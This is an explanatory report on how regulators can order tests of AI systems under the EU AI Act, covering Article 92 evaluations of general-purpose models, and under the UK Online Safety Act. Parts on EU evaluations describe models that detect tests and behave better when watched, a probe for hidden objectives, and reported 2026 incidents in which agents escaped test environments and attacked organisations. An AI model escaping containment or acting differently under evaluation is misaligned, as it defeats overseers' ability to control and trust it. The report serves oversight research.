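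Article 77 requires rights bodies to prove that the file is insufficient, but this requirement can be read in two ways. On the generous reading, a file is insufficient whenever it does not settle whether the tool discriminated in the use at issue, as would often be the case for machine-learning systems. On the strict reading, the rights body must identify a defect in the file, such as a missing result or a contradiction. A misleading file with no obvious defects would then protect a system better than an honest file with gaps.

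The generous reading fits the words better, since the test in Article 77 is whether the documents are enough to "ascertain" an infringement, not whether the provider wrote them properly. It also fits the rest of the Act. A notified body need only be dissatisfied with the provider's tests to run its own, and it would be odd to demand much more from a public body handling a discrimination complaint. But the courts have had little chance to settle the point because the duties to produce the documents have not yet taken effect.

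In Rotterdam, the choice between the strict and generous readings could have decided whether a test was justified. The city's documents raised a suspicion about the effect of language, which only a test could measure. Under the strict reading, the city could have objected to a test by saying that its list of inputs was complete and its performance figures were correct. The generous reading would have justified a test because nobody had measured the effect of language.

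The amendment may also make some files shorter. Small companies could already give the required information in a simplified form, and the July changes extended this to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. The software company in the invented case might well qualify. A shorter file would save it money and perhaps make it easier to show that the file is insufficient, but it would give the equality body less help in designing the test.

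### Who would run the tests

The right to test is of little use to an authority that has no one able to run the tests. EU law requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities enough staff, money and expertise, but some countries were slow even to choose the authorities. In early August 2026, a few days after the market surveillance rules began to apply, Denmark still had not designated who would supervise the rules nationally, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

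Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people. That unit deals with the most advanced general-purpose models, so the figure gives little indication of who would test a hiring tool. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that the Commission faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The July amendment promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

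Notified bodies that already certify products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them under certain conditions. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin.

The Act's drafters expected that some national authorities would need help. *Article 84* requires the European Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure", in effect a shared laboratory. According to *Recital 152*, its purpose is to support enforcement and strengthen member states' own capabilities. It would test systems for authorities, develop new methods and give independent advice. It could be a member state's public laboratory or one of the Commission's own.

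The laboratory could spare 27 countries from each building a team for every kind of system. In the supermarket case, though, the equality body could not send it the 500 pairs of applications directly. Under Regulation 2019/1020, such facilities carry out tests at the request of market surveillance authorities, their EU network or the Commission, so the equality body would again have to go through the national authority.

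In 2024, the Commission called for a pilot project to prepare for these laboratories. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* lists what the winning team had to deliver: a validated set of testing procedures and tools, training material for market surveillance authorities, and recommendations for permanent facilities. So when the EU adopted the AI Act, it was still looking for someone to develop the tests its inspectors would use.

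## General-purpose AI models in the EU: the power to evaluate

National authorities will check most hiring tools, but they do not supervise the general-purpose AI models that many of these tools run on. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's duties for the companies that provide these models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026, so the Commission can already order a company to let it run tests on a model without going through a national authority.

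The Act sets heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU, for instance by helping someone to make a biological weapon. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model processes in training. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, C is about 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

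### Asking the company first

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, including an account of how they trained and tested the model. The Commission can also demand any other information it needs to assess compliance, though the provider still writes the answer. For example, the Commission could ask a provider to list every time one of its models got out of a test environment, which technical documentation would not normally include.

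Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand.

### Two routes to a test

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose AI model to assess whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate models with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without first finding that information insufficient. A formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, is a particular reason to start such an investigation, but the Office can start one without an alert. In both cases, the Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives,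 but does not need the Board's consent.

The difference matters when a provider's documents are reassuring. Suppose a provider reports that it tested whether its model would help a novice make a nerve agent, and that the model refused every time. If the Office wanted to test the model to check compliance, the provider could object that the information it had supplied was sufficient. They would then have the same dispute over strict and generous readings that an equality body may face with a high-risk system. If the Office were investigating systemic risk, it could avoid this dispute and test whether the model still refuses when someone rewords the request or keeps asking.

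The two purposes overlap, however. If the model gave the instructions, that would be both a risk and evidence that the company had assessed the risk badly. A company facing a fine might complain that the Office had investigated "systemic risk" only to avoid having to show that the documents were insufficient. Article 92 does not forbid the Office to use the results of a systemic-risk investigation as evidence of a poor assessment, but a cautious official would still ask for the documents first and record which questions they did not answer.

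Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so alarming documents alone are not enough. The article sets no such condition for restricting a model's sale or withdrawing it, although these steps are more drastic.

### What the Commission can order

Article 92 provides for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or through other appropriate means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) now fills in many of the details that Article 92 left open to dispute. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

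The Commission must name the technical means, components, conditions and time limit in its decision. It may also set minimum standards for latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time).

A low limit on how many tokens an evaluator can use per minute can make a test too slow to be practical. Suppose an AI agent tries to break out of its test environment in one task out of 1,000. By the same arithmetic as for rare defects in implants, an evaluator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once. If each run uses 500,000 tokens, the test uses 1.5 billion. With a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, it would have to run continuously for more than ten days. With a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, it would finish in about half a day, and the evaluator could repeat it with different instructions and tools.

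The access may extend to source code, the model's parameters ("weights" in the regulation) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also be able to inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. But the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the parameters just to count how often a chatbot refuses a certain kind of question. This condition is still much easier to meet than the one for notified bodies, which must exhaust every other reasonable means before they can examine a trained model.

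The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede" the evaluation. This requirement should cover query caps, as well as safety filters when the evaluation aims to find out what the model can do without them. It could also cover legal constraints, such as terms of use that forbid attempts to bypass the filters.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging of its access, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. With those logs, the provider could recognise the evaluators and tailor the model's answers to them. The Commission then needs to keep a thorough record of its own, or it may be unable to prove later what the model did.

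Articles 91 and 92 do not authorise officials to enter a company's offices, although the AI Office can do so when it supervises AI systems. Officials depend on the provider to give them access to the model, and can recommend a fine if it refuses.

### What each level of access can establish

The table applies the regulation's forms of access to an agent that may try to leave its test environment.

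| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| API for the released product | How often the public version misbehaves on the evaluator's tasks, with its filters on | Whether the model itself is safe or the filters are hiding a problem |
| Internal access | What the model does without filters, and how unreleased versions behave | Whether the model acts differently when it recognises a test |
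| Internal state | Whether signals that accompany tests affect what the model does | Whether there are other such signals |
| Parameters | What abilities further training brings out | Which copy the company's servers are running |
| Hosting infrastructure | Which version is running, and what an agent can reach from inside the test environment | What the company intended |
| Source code and other employee access | What the training rewarded, and how staff handled earlier incidents | Behaviour that nobody has tested |

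One clear example is enough for an evaluator with API access to prove that a model does something harmful. Proving that it does not is much harder. If a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, that limit is one in 1,000, and it applies only to tasks like those in the test. At that rate, a model with millions of users could still fail thousands of times.

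Deeper access lets evaluators search for failures more efficiently. It also helps with models that can tell when someone is testing them. A neural network processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. Evaluators can record h while the model reads obvious tests and while it reads realistic requests, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average of h in tests − average of h in realistic use

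They then run the tests again, subtracting a multiple of v from h as the model works. If the model now behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. The subtraction can also damage the model in other ways, so evaluators need to compare the result with the effect of subtracting a random list of numbers of the same size. Anthropic tried this kind of intervention on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often.

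*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with access to the parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only API access, failed. One failed team is weak evidence, and the experiment does not separate the value of the parameters from that of the training data. The implementing regulation does not list training data, so the Commission would have to ask for it as part of employee-level access or request it under Article 91.

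### Choosing the evaluators

The Commission can use its own small evaluation unit or appoint independent experts. It may pick them through an open call, keep a standing list from such a call, or use an ordinary EU procurement procedure.

The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly to evaluate a model. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, they serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, and most work in academia. The panel can also issue the alert that leads to an evaluation, so the same person might help issue the alert and then test the model. That would save time, but the company could object that the evaluator had already taken a position.

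When judging experts' independence, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also look at their earlier appointments and at any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Banning everyone with such a contract would exclude many of the most experienced people, since outside testers of advanced models have often worked by agreement with the developers.

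A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This makes it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another. It also means that reasonable doubt about an expert's independence is unlikely to be enough to remove them.

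### Trade secrets, theft and dangerous results

Companies have good reasons to worry about this kind of access. Someone might steal a model's parameters, and evaluators who see the code and training methods may later work for a competitor.

The law protects what evaluators learn mainly through duties of confidentiality. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, and its experts must commit to the same standard. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess their information security. The EU treaty's duty of professional secrecy also applies and continues after the work ends. These rules should deter an evaluator from selling what they learned, but they do not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into an evaluator's computer.

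The best protection against theft of a model's parameters is to avoid making another copy. The implementing regulation permits access to the parameters without requiring the company to hand them over, so evaluators could work on the company's own machines. Casper and colleagues, who argued that black-box audits are too weak, suggest that auditors use white-box tools through a restricted interface or in a secure facility.

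A daily limit on data leaving the secure facility also helps, because the parameters take up far more space than the transcripts. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, while the 1.5 billion tokens of text in the earlier example would take up about 6 gigabytes. If the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, evaluators could take away the full transcripts on the first day, but a thief would need 200 days to extract the parameters.

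However, a company can more easily watch evaluators who work on its machines. If the Commission has the logging switched off to prevent this, the company's security team may not notice that someone has stolen an evaluator's password. The regulation's limit on this power allows a compromise. For instance, the company could record how much data leaves the facility but not what the evaluators ask.

The results can be dangerous as well. If evaluators find that a model can plan a cyberattack or design a toxin, they may be left holding the plan or the design. If they have trained the model to stop refusing, they also have a more dangerous version of it. An agent might escape while the Commission's experts are testing it, as agents did during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. The regulation requires experts to protect sensitive information but has no specific rules on containing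 an agent or destroying harmful outputs, so the Commission would have to include such rules in the conditions of each evaluation.

### From an evaluation to a fine

The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market. It can order them only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the law. The regulation does not require the Commission to complete an evaluation first.

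Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes, in at least 12-point type. The company gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts it hires can usually see much more, under strict terms.

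A company needs these rights to challenge a faulty test, but exercising them may make the test unsuitable for reuse. If the Commission relies on secret questions to prove a breach, the company's outside experts will probably see them, so evaluators would be wise to write new ones for the next evaluation.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Above a turnover of €500 million, 3% is the higher figure, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses access to its model, so a company can't count on a lower fine by refusing a test it expects to fail.

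The Commission has five years from the date of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

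Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the AI Office had begun by sending questions to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In a speech in Dublin five days later, Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

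The panel then contributed its own questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the two companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether this had affected the EU and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security.

If the Office found the voluntary documents inadequate, it would still have to make formal requests and judge the replies before starting a compliance evaluation. Article 92 requires that information gathered under Article 91 be insufficient, and documents that a company volunteers do not obviously count. The Office could skip the formal requests by investigating systemic risk instead.

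*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources, described as people familiar with the matter, expected proceedings to open in December or possibly January. The Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg only that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the proceedings were still a reported plan, and the Commission had announced no order for access to either company's models.

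Evaluators could run the current models to see whether they still try to escape and whether the new safeguards work. To find out what happened in July, though, the Office mostly needs logs and internal messages. It could try to reproduce the escapes, but only if the companies had kept the same model versions, tools and test environments.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act has an exemption for testing. *All Governances Papers*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models or systems before a company places them on the market or puts them into service.

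Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not cover development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent had been put into service because it escaped. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from this exemption, but that probably does not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody had intended these agents to operate outside one.

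An unnamed Commission official interpreted the exemption more narrowly in comments to Euronews. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want to step in, but it does not fit the text very well. Scannell's argument is stronger on this point, because the exemption ends when a company releases a model or starts using it, and an escape is neither a release nor a use by the company.

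The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. If the exemption covered everything done in development, the word "development" would have little effect here. The Commission could therefore treat the escapes as evidence that a company had neglected this duty. According to Stanciuc, the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which seems to be a similar argument. The companies could reply that the duty applies only to models they have released, not to those still in testing. Much would then depend on which models escaped, and whether the companies had released them or did so later.

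Apollo Research suggests another way around the exemption. A company may use a model for its own work, such as writing code, long before releasing it to the public, and the Act arguably applies from this internal release. The argument is weaker if all the staff who use the model are in California, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service for a company's own use refers to use in the EU. But the Act also covers some systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output, so having an office in Dublin or Paris might be enough for the Act to apply.

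If the courts read the exemption broadly, the Office may have no right to evaluate a model until the company releases it, which could take months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and a model can do harm from inside the company in that time.

The AI Office is already considering how outsiders could study models earlier. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office wants experts to discuss whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, and on what grounds a provider might redact or delay their report. A company could agree to such an evaluation however the courts interpret the exemption, but whether the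 Office could require one before release would still depend on that interpretation.

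## Online platforms in the UK: tests that Ofcom can order and watch

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can require a company that runs a social media service or search engine to test its own software and report the results. Ofcom does not have to find the company's documents insufficient first. It can watch the test, but the company's staff run it, so Ofcom gets much less access than the European Commission can order for general-purpose models.

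The Act requires platforms to assess how likely users are to come across illegal posts and how likely children are to come across harmful ones, and to take proportionate measures against both. Many of these measures are machine-learning systems. A recommender chooses the posts in each user's feed, a classifier picks out posts for moderators to check or remove, and other models estimate users' ages. If a company breaches its duties, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

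### Where the power to order a test comes from

Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom send a notice requiring "any information" that it needs for its online safety work. The recipient may have to "obtain or generate" the information. The section mentions tests only in subsection (3), which lets Ofcom watch remotely, in real time, how a service's systems and algorithms operate. Paragraph (b) of that subsection also lets Ofcom watch the results of a test required by a notice under subsection (1).

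Ofcom's *Guidance for information gathering powers under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2025) says in a footnote that a notice under section 100(1) can require a test, because subsection (3) refers to tests required under subsection (1). This reading is probably right, since the reference in subsection (3) would otherwise have no purpose. The official notes published with the Act also discuss which data a service should use "when performing a test". A company could still object that Parliament expressly wrote a power to require tests into Schedule 12 to the Act, and would have done the same in section 100 if it had wanted to.

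The main limit is in subsection (4), which requires Ofcom's use of the power to be proportionate to how it will use the information. Ofcom also cannot demand material covered by legal privilege, such as a lawyer's advice.

### Tests on the company's premises

Schedule 12 of the Act lets Ofcom enter a platform's premises without a warrant after giving seven days' notice, and require staff to perform a test during the visit. For a formal audit, Ofcom must give at least 28 days' notice and may charge the company for reasonable costs. In both cases, it can watch a test only on equipment at the premises, and it has no power to visit premises abroad. It can, however, use a remote viewing notice for a company with no office in Britain.

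A magistrate can issue a warrant if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and relevant evidence is on the premises. One of several further conditions must apply, for example that the company has refused entry or that a warning would defeat the purpose of the visit. Ofcom may then search, copy documents and seize equipment.

| Power | Minimum warning | What Ofcom gets |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice requiring a test | None fixed; the notice sets a deadline | Results from a test that staff run |
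| The same notice with remote viewing | 7 days | A live view of the test |
| Inspection without a warrant | 7 days | A view of the test on the company's equipment |
| Audit | 28 days | A view of the test, documents, and interviews with willing staff |
| Search under a warrant | None, if a warning would defeat the purpose | Documents, equipment and stored information |

The Schedule does not list tests among Ofcom's powers under a warrant. Ofcom's officials may operate equipment they find, but only to extract stored information in a readable form. They can also require "any assistance" they reasonably need, and Ofcom might argue that this includes running a test. Unless that argument succeeds, Ofcom can order a test only on visits it has announced in advance. On a surprise visit, it could still obtain logs, release records and test results the company had not disclosed.

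### What the guidance tells companies to expect

Ofcom's guidance is not binding, but Ofcom promises to explain any departure from it. Ofcom will normally set the test's parameters in the notice, such as what to measure and under which conditions, and will generally discuss them with the company first, for instance by sending a draft. It does not expect to order open-ended or continuous tests, although it may have staff repeat a test later to check whether a fix has worked.

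Either Ofcom or the company can supply the test data. To test whether a classifier detects a certain kind of illegal post, Ofcom is likely to provide the examples itself, through a secure file transfer and possibly with password protection. It may instead specify a dataset for the company to assemble, such as a representative sample of users from certain groups. Ofcom expects to do this when it cannot compile suitable data itself, for example because it does not have the posts that a platform's own rules prohibit.

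Where a company has a test environment, Ofcom expects to use it except in rare cases. If there is none, or it is unsuitable, Ofcom may have staff run the test on the servers that deliver the live service, after considering how this might affect users, for example by slowing the service down.

Ofcom will usually ask for totals, averages and percentages rather than records of individual users. This protects privacy, but Ofcom has to decide which breakdowns it needs before it sees the results. Otherwise it may receive a single average and have to send another notice to get the breakdown.

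Ofcom generally expects an ordinary video call with a shared screen to be enough for remote viewing. It plans to keep remote viewing for more serious or complex cases. Officials cannot control the service or alter the test equipment, even if the test uses the live service.

### What watching can establish

When Ofcom watches a test, the company finds it harder to report only the best of several runs. Suppose 65% of teenagers' accounts receive at least one harmful post. In a test of 100 accounts, chance alone would typically move the result by about five percentage points. If the company's staff ran the test ten times in private and reported only the lowest figure, it would be around 58%. If Ofcom decides in advance that the run it watches will count, the company cannot choose a better one afterwards.

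Watching also lets Ofcom check whether staff follow the agreed steps, and ask why an account failed to load or somebody restarted the program. It can catch honest mistakes, which matter because written answers are sometimes wrong. Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with statutory requests for information* (2026) found in November that Meta had answered five questions inaccurately across two notices. Ofcom had sent those notices under the older Communications Act 2003, and they did not order tests.

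Ofcom cannot confirm from a shared screen which software is producing the results. The platform's staff could run an older recommender, switch on a filter that ordinary users do not have, or display results prepared earlier. The draft notice and the week's warning would give them time to do this. They would also know when a test was taking place because they would be running it, whereas Volkswagen needed software to recognise an emissions test.

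Ofcom can reduce these risks without touching the keyboard. It could:

- hold back the password to the test data until the call begins
- choose some of the accounts or posts at random during the call
- have staff compute cryptographic hashes of the model and settings, then compare them with the company's release records
- demand the logs of the test and of any rehearsals
- repeat part of the test without much warning.

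The hashes help only if Ofcom has reason to trust the program that computes them and the records they are compared with. The law also deters deception, because knowingly or recklessly giving Ofcom materially false information is a crime, and Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who may also face prosecution. That threat may stop an engineer from fabricating a test, even one who is willing to present a flattering one.

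Ofcom can also require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert. The company must give the expert any assistance they reasonably need, which could bring Ofcom closer to an independent test if that included operating the system. However, the power is to obtain a report, so a company might dispute how much control the expert should have.

### A test of the feed for teenagers

Suppose Ofcom wants to know whether a video app recommends posts that promote eating disorders to accounts aged 13 to 17. The Act puts such posts in its most serious category of legal but harmful content, along with pornography and posts that promote suicide or self-harm. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026), section 12 of the Act requires platforms to use proportionate systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering content in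 this category.

Ofcom's notice might require staff to test the recommender that British users have on a given day, with its usual filters, using 1,000 accounts created in the test environment, 200 for each age from 13 to 17. Half the accounts would linger on dieting videos, and the other half would show no particular interest. Staff would record the first 200 posts recommended to each account. The recommender would choose from a copy of everything available to British users that week, because any recommender would look safe if it had no harmful posts to choose from.

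Someone then has to decide which of the recommended posts promote eating disorders. Using the company's own classifier would be cheapest, but its mistakes may be the reason those posts are in the feed. If it recognised only 600 out of 900 harmful recommendations, the count would be a third too low. Ofcom could have independent reviewers label the posts instead. The same popular posts would appear in many feeds, so there would be far fewer than 200,000 to label.

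The results might look like this:

| Accounts | Posts recommended | Harmful posts | Accounts shown at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular interest | 100,000 | 50 (0.05%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |
| Interested in dieting | 100,000 | 850 (0.85%) | 325 of 500 (65%) |
| All | 200,000 | 900 (0.45%) | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) |

A company that had to supply only the overall share of posts could truthfully report that more than 99.5% of its recommendations were free of this content. The last column describes the risk to a child much better. It is also the right column for judging how much chance could have affected the result, because an account that watches one harmful video is likely to be offered more, so the 100,000 posts are not independent observations. For 500 accounts, the 95% margin of error on the 65% figure is about four percentage points.

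To see what the child protections achieve, staff could run another 500 accounts that behave identically but belong to adults. If 70% of those were shown a harmful post, the teenagers' rate would be only five points lower. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 500) ≈ 3 points

so the test would not show convincingly that the protections made any difference.

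Even then, Ofcom would not have proved a breach. The law requires proportionate systems designed to prevent exposure, and a system can meet that standard even if some harmful posts get through. The company could argue that it uses the best available classifier, or that its reviewers would soon have removed the posts. Ofcom could answer these arguments more easily if the test had also included a stricter setting, and that setting had cut exposure sharply while removing few harmless posts.

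The test also misses children whom the app takes for adults. If m is the share of children it misidentifies in this way, then

exposure among children = (1 − m) × rate on child accounts + m × rate on adult accounts

Suppose the company improves the feed until only 10% of the teenage accounts are shown a harmful post, while the adult rate stays at 70%. If the app mistakes one child in five for an adult, 22% of children would still see a harmful post (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70%). Nearly two thirds of those children would be on accounts classed as adult, which a test of "ages 13 to 17" would not cover, so Ofcom would need to test the age checks as well.

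Ofcom has evidence that recommendation feeds are the main way children reach harmful content. In May 2026 it said that neither TikTok nor YouTube had made significant new commitments to make their feeds safer, according to Reuters' *TikTok, YouTube lag on UK child safety as rivals act, regulator says* (2026). In July it opened an investigation of TikTok, partly because models that infer a user's age, such as TikTok's, may have failed to identify many children. Ofcom said it would first use its formal powers to gather evidence, but did not say whether that would include a test.

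### When the test environment differs from the live service

A test environment can contain the same model as the live service and still produce a different feed, because a recommender's output also depends on the posts available, each user's history, what is currently popular and the filters applied to the results. A copy may have last month's posts or accounts with no links to real users. On a busy evening, the live service might skip a slow safety filter to keep the feed loading quickly, which an idle test server would never do. Platforms also often experiment by giving different versions to different groups of users, so there may be no single live version to copy.

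Checking the model's hash would reveal none of this. Ofcom would have to compare the two services' outputs. One way is to take requests that the live service has already handled, replay them in the test environment with the same user histories and available posts, and measure how far the recommendations agree:

overlap = posts that appear in both feeds ÷ posts in each feed

Recommenders often include some randomness, so even the live service may return different feeds for identical requests. Staff therefore also need to send identical requests to the live service in quick succession and compare the feeds. If two live feeds share 90% of their posts on average, but a live feed and a test feed share only 60%, this randomness does not explain the difference.

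Measuring the outcome of interest in both the test environment and the live service is a better check than relying on a high overlap, because the harmful posts may be among the few that differ. In the invented example, 65% of the 500 dieting accounts in the test environment were shown a harmful post. Suppose staff also set up 100 such accounts on the live service, and 80 were shown one. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so the test environment almost certainly made the feed look safer than it was. Ofcom could then find the cause, or argue that the environment was unsuitable and order the full test on the live service.

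Replaying real requests for this comparison may involve children's personal data, which the company would have to process lawfully, although it could send Ofcom only the totals. A modest check on the live service would still be worthwhile whenever a company's test produces a reassuring result, but Ofcom does not mention one in its guidance on test environments.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a power better suited to live experiments. Section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 expressly lets it require some large technology companies to perform a specified demonstration or test and to vary their usual conduct. These are companies that the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status", such as Google and Apple, or is investigating for that purpose. The CMA could order a search company to show a random group of users a different ranking and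 compare their clicks with those of other users. This power is close to the one that Cohen and colleagues proposed for American agencies. But the CMA has it to protect competition, so it could not use the power to find out whether a feed is safe for children.

### Ofcom's own accounts and the X investigation

An inspector can open an ordinary account and test the live service without warning the company or relying on its staff or test environment. The Ada Lovelace Institute described such accounts, known as "sock puppets", in 2021. However, an inspector with a few dozen accounts can't tell how many real users have the same experience, and the company may detect the accounts and close them. Age checks are also hard to test this way, because an adult can enter a child's date of birth but can't easily pass for a child on camera.

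In February and March 2026, Ofcom carried out "behavioural audits" of five major platforms using accounts it ran itself. It listed the audits as research on media literacy (people's ability to understand and use online services), not as part of an enforcement case.

Ofcom was also investigating X at the time. It opened the case on 12 January 2026 after widespread reports that people were using Grok, the chatbot built into X, to create sexual images of real people without their consent, possibly including children. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case covered the company's risk assessments and its duties to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content.

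Ofcom reported on 14 October that, under specific conditions, accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could still reach pornography behind its age gate. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. After Ofcom raised it, X made immediate changes so that the gate would apply consistently.

A policy stating that X restricts pornography to verified adults would not have revealed the fault. Ofcom says that it found the fault by analysing evidence and that it used its formal powers in the investigation, but it does not say whether the evidence was a test, internal records or something else. It also does not link the finding to the behavioural audits.

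Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It stopped assessing whether X had broken its duties on content harmful to children, without reaching a decision, and said it might return to the question if new information emerged. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and Ofcom had announced no decision on the images that prompted it.

Testing Grok for the most serious of those images would be difficult even with X's cooperation. Making an indecent image of a child is normally a crime in Britain, so an inspector could not simply ask the chatbot for one to see whether it refused. Logs of users' requests and records of when X changed its safeguards may be more useful here than a new test.

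### When a demand is too heavy

*Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the first court ruling on Ofcom's power to demand data under the Act came on 30 October 2026, in R (Meta Platforms Inc) v Office of Communications. The case concerned information that Ofcom had demanded from Meta, TikTok and X in February under section 100, and did not involve tests. Ofcom had demanded six kinds of information, on subjects including user numbers, content moderation, and how often British users had appealed against moderation decisions. *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Ofcom also wanted to know how many users had been exposed to harmful content.

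At the October hearing, the companies called the demands "extremely onerous", according to Law360's *Ofcom Data Demand Exceeds Its Powers, Tech Giants Say*. X said that no regulator had ever sent it a more burdensome request and that complying would cost it millions of pounds. The High Court rejected the argument that the demands were disproportionate because the companies had not shown that the burden was too great, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. A platform that objects to a test will therefore probably need to support any large estimate with evidence of the work involved.

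A test may be easier to defend than those demands were. To count how many users saw harmful posts, a platform has to search its records of millions of people, and it can count only the posts it recognised as harmful. A test with 1,000 invented accounts needs much less data and can include posts that the platform's classifier misses. But a company without a test environment might have to build one, which would be hard for a small company. Under its guidance, Ofcom considers the recipient's size, its costs and whether the information is available elsewhere, among other factors.

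The guidance also says that Ofcom will typically use the least burdensome power that achieves its aims. In most cases, it will therefore read documents first, as EU law often requires. The difference is that, to block a test, a British platform has to argue that the test would be disproportionate, not merely show that its documentation is complete.

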